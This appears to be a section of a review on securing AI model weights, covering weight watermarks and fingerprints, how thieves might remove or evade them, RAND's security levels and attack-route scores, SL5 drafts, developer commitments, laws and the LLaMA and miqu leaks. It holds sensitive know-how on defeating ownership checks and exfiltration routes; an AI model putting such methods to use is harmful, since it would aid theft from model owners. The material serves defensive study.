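A forensic watermark is a message hidden in the weights. Brown and colleagues used 128 bits to record the time and the server or data centre, so a company that found a stolen copy could work out where the theft happened. They spread each bit over many randomly chosen weights in one matrix.

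Suppose the defender hides one bit in a million weights with a typical size of 0.02. To encode a 1, the defender moves each weight up or down by 0.00012, following a secret random pattern. To encode a 0, the defender reverses every move. To read the bit, the defender flips the sign of every weight that the pattern for 1 moves down, then adds up all million. The changes add up to 120 for a 1 and -120 for a 0, while the original weights mostly cancel and typically contribute about 20 in either direction. A positive total therefore means 1, and a negative total means 0. The signal is six times the typical background, the strength that Brown and colleagues chose.

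Marking a matrix took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 with the weights and sample data already loaded, so a company could give every server its own code and renew it often. Brown and colleagues adjusted the pattern to reduce interference from later training. After fine-tuning on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole message.

The error-correcting code has 511 bits, including 64 check bits, and can repair about seven errors. An error rate of 3% would mean about 15 errors, so complete recovery needed either a lower error rate or a decoder that used the known padding, which makes up most of the message.

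#### Would it survive compression and repair?

The thief in the same paper compresses the weights to about one bit each, then trains the model on up to a billion tokens to repair it, more than 800 times the amount used in the watermark test. Brown and colleagues did not test whether the watermark survives that compression and training.

The pattern could plausibly survive the compression. At one bit per weight, the theoretical minimum error is 25% of the variance. If compression damages the pattern and the weights equally, that error reduces the signal from 6 to 6 × √0.75 = 5.2 times the background. At 0.1 bits per weight, the error is at least 87% and the signal falls to about 2.2 times the background. The defender would then misread about 1.5% of the bits, roughly the most the code can repair.

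The effect of repair training is harder to predict. Changes unrelated to the secret pattern would have to be larger than the weights themselves to halve the ratio of signal to background. A signal six times the background should produce about one wrong bit in a billion. If the measured error rate was close to 3% after only 1.2 million tokens, training damages the watermark much more than this calculation predicts.

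Brown and colleagues also did not test deliberate removal of the marks. A thief who knew that a company used them might add noise to the marked matrix or retrain it heavily. Marking many matrices would make removal harder and would take a tenth of a second per matrix, but Brown and colleagues tested only one matrix and assumed that others would behave similarly.

### How other watermarks compare

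Other researchers have tested weight watermarks against more kinds of change. *SEAL* (2025) reports that, when the owner can read the weights, its watermark has an average bit-error rate of 0.95% after fine-tuning, distillation, quantization and merging with other models.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes a watermark for identifying which customer leaked a copy. The owner trains a set of small adapters once, then merges a different combination into each customer's model as an identifying code. The owner could still read the code from the weights after two common methods had reduced them to 2 bits, and after a third had reduced them to 3. The code also survived 300 steps of fine-tuning. These tests are closer to Brown and colleagues' attack, but milder than its one-bit compression and billion tokens of repair.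 The watermarked models kept 96.9% of their accuracy on average, but one lost 7.4 points on a reading test.

Customers can also average their copies to obscure the codes. With 100 customers and the larger codes, Liu and colleagues identified at least one culprit even when all 100 colluded. With 10,000 customers, one of those codes worked reliably only against groups of up to eight.

A thief can disguise a copy with the same kinds of output-preserving changes a defender might use. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* that two earlier watermarks fail when a thief reorders the weights. To fix this, they match each row of the suspect model's token table to the most similar row in the original and restore the order before reading the mark. They report that their own watermark resists reordering, rescaling and multiplication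 by invertible matrices, as well as ordinary fine-tuning and compression.

### Fingerprints that need no preparation

An owner who didn't mark a model before it was stolen can check a suspected copy for the model's fingerprint, a set of features it already had. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the singular values of the query–key and value–output weight products as the fingerprint. Disguises that preserve these products leave the fingerprint unchanged.

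One fingerprinting test compared Llama-2-7B with disguised, retrained and unrelated models, where a score near 1 indicated shared origin. For a copy with reordered weights, comparing the weights directly gave a score of 0.39, while the fingerprint gave 0.98. The fingerprint gave 0.89 for a descendant pruned to 1.3 billion weights. One unrelated model scored zero, but another, OPT-6.7B, scored 0.50, so the owner needs to choose the threshold for shared origin carefully.

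Fingerprints can show that a copy came from a particular model, but not which server or customer it came from if they all had identical weights.

### False claims of ownership

Anyone who can choose the secret pattern after seeing a model can "find" their own name in it. For example, if three weights are positive, negative and positive, a claimant can say that this sequence spells their initials. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) explains that stronger error correction does not help, because the false message contains no errors.

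The solution is to register a timestamped cryptographic commitment to the watermark's message and key before any dispute. The commitment hides the message and key until the owner reveals them, and prevents anyone from changing them. The earlier registration would also support the real owner if a thief added a second watermark to a stolen copy and claimed the model.

Registering a fingerprint openly would show thieves what to remove. In *FIT-Print* (2025), an attacker who knew the registered fingerprint and trained the model to remove it changed 14.9% of the fingerprint's bits. This was too few to prevent identification, but the attacker did slightly better than one who knew nothing about the fingerprint.

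### Gaining access to the stolen copy

Tracing helps only after a theft, and only if the owner can examine the copy. In 2024 an anonymous user posted the language model miqu-1-70b online. Mistral, the French company that developed it, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. Anyone could inspect those weights, so a watermark specific to each customer might have identified the source. If a government used a stolen model privately, the owner would be unable to check the copy for a watermark.

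If someone sells access to a stolen model without releasing it, the owner might obtain the weights through a court order. Otherwise the owner has to look for evidence of copying in the model's answers. Llama3-V's developers withdrew it in 2024 after public testing of its answers suggested that they had copied another open model without credit.

Secret questions are less reliable against someone who expects them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues tested ten schemes in which the owner sends such questions and checks for telltale answers. A dishonest host who detected or altered these exchanges made 94% to 100% of the checks fail for nine schemes and 65% for the tenth, while keeping the model useful to customers. A thief may also be able to train the answers away. In *MEraser* (2025), Zhang, Xu and colleagues removed fingerprints of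 this type with fewer than 1,000 training examples.

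## What do security standards require, and what do developers do?

Shielding a chip against radio measurements does little to protect a model's weights if a stolen password opens the weight file. RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, tried to compare such risks in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 routes to a model's weights. They include bribing an employee, exploiting a software flaw, corrupting a supplier and breaking into the building. The list also includes query-based extraction, distillation and side channels.

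RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It generally listed an attack route only if it found evidence that the route had been used against some digital system. For several routes specific to AI, it instead accepted the view of most of the experts that the attack was likely to emerge. A listed route may therefore never have been used to steal a model.

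### Five levels for five attackers

RAND defines each security level by the attacker that a system at that level could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an insider's access |
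| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The budgets exclude resources an attacker already has, such as the infrastructure a state agency may have built over decades and its legal power to intercept communications. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could "plausibly" stop most operations by such agencies.

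RAND's SL3 covers both criminal groups and disgruntled senior researchers because defending against either takes a similar investment. The researchers have far less money and expertise than a criminal group but may already have access to sensitive systems.

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it and adds redundancy, with two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

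### Where the attacks rank

RAND scored every route from 1 to 5 for each type of attacker. A score of 1 means at most a 20% chance of success, each further point adds 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the scores:

| Route | Amateurs | Professionals | Syndicates and insiders | State agencies | Top state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
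| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Query-based extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, not on a well-defended AI developer. An attack counts as successful even if it only brings the attacker closer to the weights, so the side-channel category is broader than the attacks described earlier. For example, measuring a processor to recover an encryption key would count, even if nobody could recover a whole network that way. A score of 3 for the top state attackers is therefore consistent with the failure of simulated power attacks on deep networks.

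The scores summarise expert opinions, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. Side channels were among the routes they disagreed about most. RAND also marked extraction and distillation as attacks that could change very rapidly. Distillation already looks more feasible than it did in 2024, given the campaigns that US agencies have since described.

A low score can still matter if the attacker keeps trying. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, because whatever stops the first may also stop the rest.

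Compression helps a thief finish a theft that began with a stolen password or a software flaw, so it is not one of the 38 routes. But RAND assumes that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent, and compression weakens that assumption.

### What each level requires

RAND places a defence at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 on the matching route, with some adjustments after consulting the experts. For the attacks in this reference, the 2024 benchmarks include these measures:

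| Attack | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and distillation through queries | Limits on queries per account; blocking of suspicious queries | Altering the model's outputs before release | Constant response time |
| Theft from a server | Restricted software interfaces to the weights; approval by several people | Hardware limits on the output rate; confidential computing | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |
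| Side channels | – | Protection against the simplest emission attacks | Added noise, time delays and other advanced measures |

A restricted interface lets researchers run or study a model without giving them a general way to read and copy the file. RAND considers this practical because most work with weights doesn't need unrestricted access. At SL3, the code behind the interface must also be simple and use as little outside software as possible, so that an intruder has fewer flaws to exploit.

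The experts overwhelmingly supported two measures, sound basic infrastructure and confidential computing (the use of trusted execution environments). RAND wrote in mid-2024 that confidential computing was not yet ready for production, and researchers have since broken several versions of it.

Some of the experts thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Anthropic's egress controls show that a large provider can operate with some limit, but they don't show how much a limit low enough to stop someone from slowly extracting the weights would harm legitimate use.

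### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND said its 2024 benchmarks were not a complete standard or a compliance regime. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which RAND published on 25 August 2026, is much more specific. It proposes 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 "high-feasibility" attack routes, and RAND expects that a company could phase them in within 6 to 12 months.

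In the 2024 table, 29 of the 38 routes score above 1 for syndicates and insiders. These include network intrusion, bribery and distillation, but not side channels or query-based extraction. If the 2026 framework keeps that division, it covers those two attacks only at SL4 and SL5. However, the count has risen from 29 to 31, so RAND has evidently revised the routes, their scores or the cut-off, and one of the two attacks may now be among the 31.

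The practical effect on query-based extraction would be small either way, because the query limits that SL3 needs against distillation also slow extraction. Side channels are different, because stronger passwords and software interfaces don't reduce a chip's emissions. But the guards and locked data centres that SL2 and SL3 already require keep most attackers from getting close enough to measure those emissions.

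### Work on SL4 and SL5

Rinberg and colleagues present inference verification as a way of moving from SL3 to SL4. It would also be part of the basis for SL5.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. The standard sets out requirements for a network with no outside connection. Inside the network, the most valuable weights stay in separate "Weight Enclaves", each of which is in a single building and runs only signed and tested code. The standard also calls for shielded racks, tamper-resistant accelerators and encrypted links between chips.

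Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. The limit would have to be about 0.7 gigabytes a day for the 259-gigabyte compressed model from the earlier sections to take at least a year to send out. One group of 20 AI researchers was estimated to receive roughly that much from its tools each day. Thiergart and colleagues therefore suggest processing results inside the enclave and keeping hidden reasoning there, as Greenblatt also suggests.

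The same limit could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly, so staff would have to carry large amounts of data between them on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether this rules out distributed training, and whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state.

Current chips don't meet the draft's requirements either. The draft requires an accelerator to protect itself even if an attacker controls the host computer, but on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a trusted execution environment in the main processor. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security promises. According to the draft, existing chips also cannot stop an intruder from combining several permitted operations to carry out a theft.

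This network has no publicly accessible parts, so it can't serve ordinary customers. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best model mainly to automate its own research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes an SL5 design for running finished models. The design divides the data centre into sealed parts joined by data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

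RAND says that such a centre could be built today with proven technology, although it wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The 2024 report was largely about models that customers reach over the internet, whereas the new design runs fixed software and has very limited connections. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. No one has yet demonstrated a way to sell a chatbot to millions of people at SL5.

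### What developers say they do

Some companies promise protections for future models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for models that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, only a small number of experts would have access to a model in the highest risk category, and Meta would protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. This wording leaves Meta considerable discretion.

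Anthropic reported in 2025 that, under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, two people must authorise access to weights and staff computers run only approved software. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 was meant to stop, while RAND's SL3 covers even a senior member of the research team.

OpenAI told VentureBeat (*Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*) that it offers its most capable models through an interface partly to keep control of the weights. In 2024 it said that access to storage holding sensitive weights needs approval from more than one person. It also proposed that the industry's future AI accelerators support confidential computing, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached the chip.

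These are the companies' own statements, not findings by outside auditors. RAND's benchmarks require external security reviews from SL2 upwards. SL3 requires an elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, and SL4 requires repeated attempts to steal the weights. Outsiders would learn much more from the published scope and results of these tests than from a list of controls. In a 2026 report on protecting the research ideas behind AI models, RAND says only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels.

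Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, as did a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The draft says that their contributions don't imply endorsement. Contributing also doesn't commit a company to adopting the standard.

### Legal duties

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to provide "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate" by reference to RAND's levels or any particular attacker.

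California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. Developers still choose their own measures, but the law now requires them to follow the framework they publish.

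Neither law tells a company to mask its chips' power use, limit its outgoing traffic or use confidential computing.

### Known leaks

RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The files probably came from someone with approved access, though Meta did not publicly name the person.

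The second was miqu-1-70b, the Mistral model that an employee of an early-access customer leaked in 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, described the file as a quantized and watermarked version of an older model. Quantization compresses the weights, but it is an ordinary way to make a model cheaper to run. The leaker already had the file and didn't need to shrink it to get it past an egress limit.

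Neither leak involved a side channel or query-based extraction, and there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights by either method. The leaks are good evidence that trusted recipients are a risk, but the lack of confirmed thefts is weaker evidence that states don't use more advanced methods. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A government that stole weights would also have little reason to post them online, as the leakers of LLaMA and miqu did.

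### Ordinary security first, or hardware now?

RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before spending heavily on the next. Its scores support this order, giving a criminal group a better than 80% chance of making progress by tricking staff at a poorly protected company, and at most a 20% chance with a side channel. Experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk, and many called basic infrastructure essential because other defences depend on it. A tamper-resistant chip will still run a model for an intruder with valid credentials and permission to use it.

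Thiergart and colleagues argue that waiting would make SL5 impossible to reach in time. A company can tighten its password rules in weeks, but chip designers need years to add security features, and a customer can't influence a design that is already finished. The same applies to shielded buildings. The deadline assumes that AI systems will be able to automate AI research by about 2028, which would give states a much stronger reason to steal those systems.

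The experts RAND consulted disagreed about which security level to aim for, as well as the order in which to adopt measures. Some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Anyone who holds either view has little reason to pay for SL5 hardware. Some experts also wanted to limit access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

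RAND makes an exception to its own advice for companies that need to climb several security levels within a few years, which it says should start on the slowest measures while they finish the basic ones. This seems the better plan for a company that expects states to target its models, because the early hardware work is mostly negotiating with chip makers and designing buildings, which needn't delay better passwords or tighter access. Starting that work early would be a poor use of money for a company that hasn't yet found all the copies of its weights.
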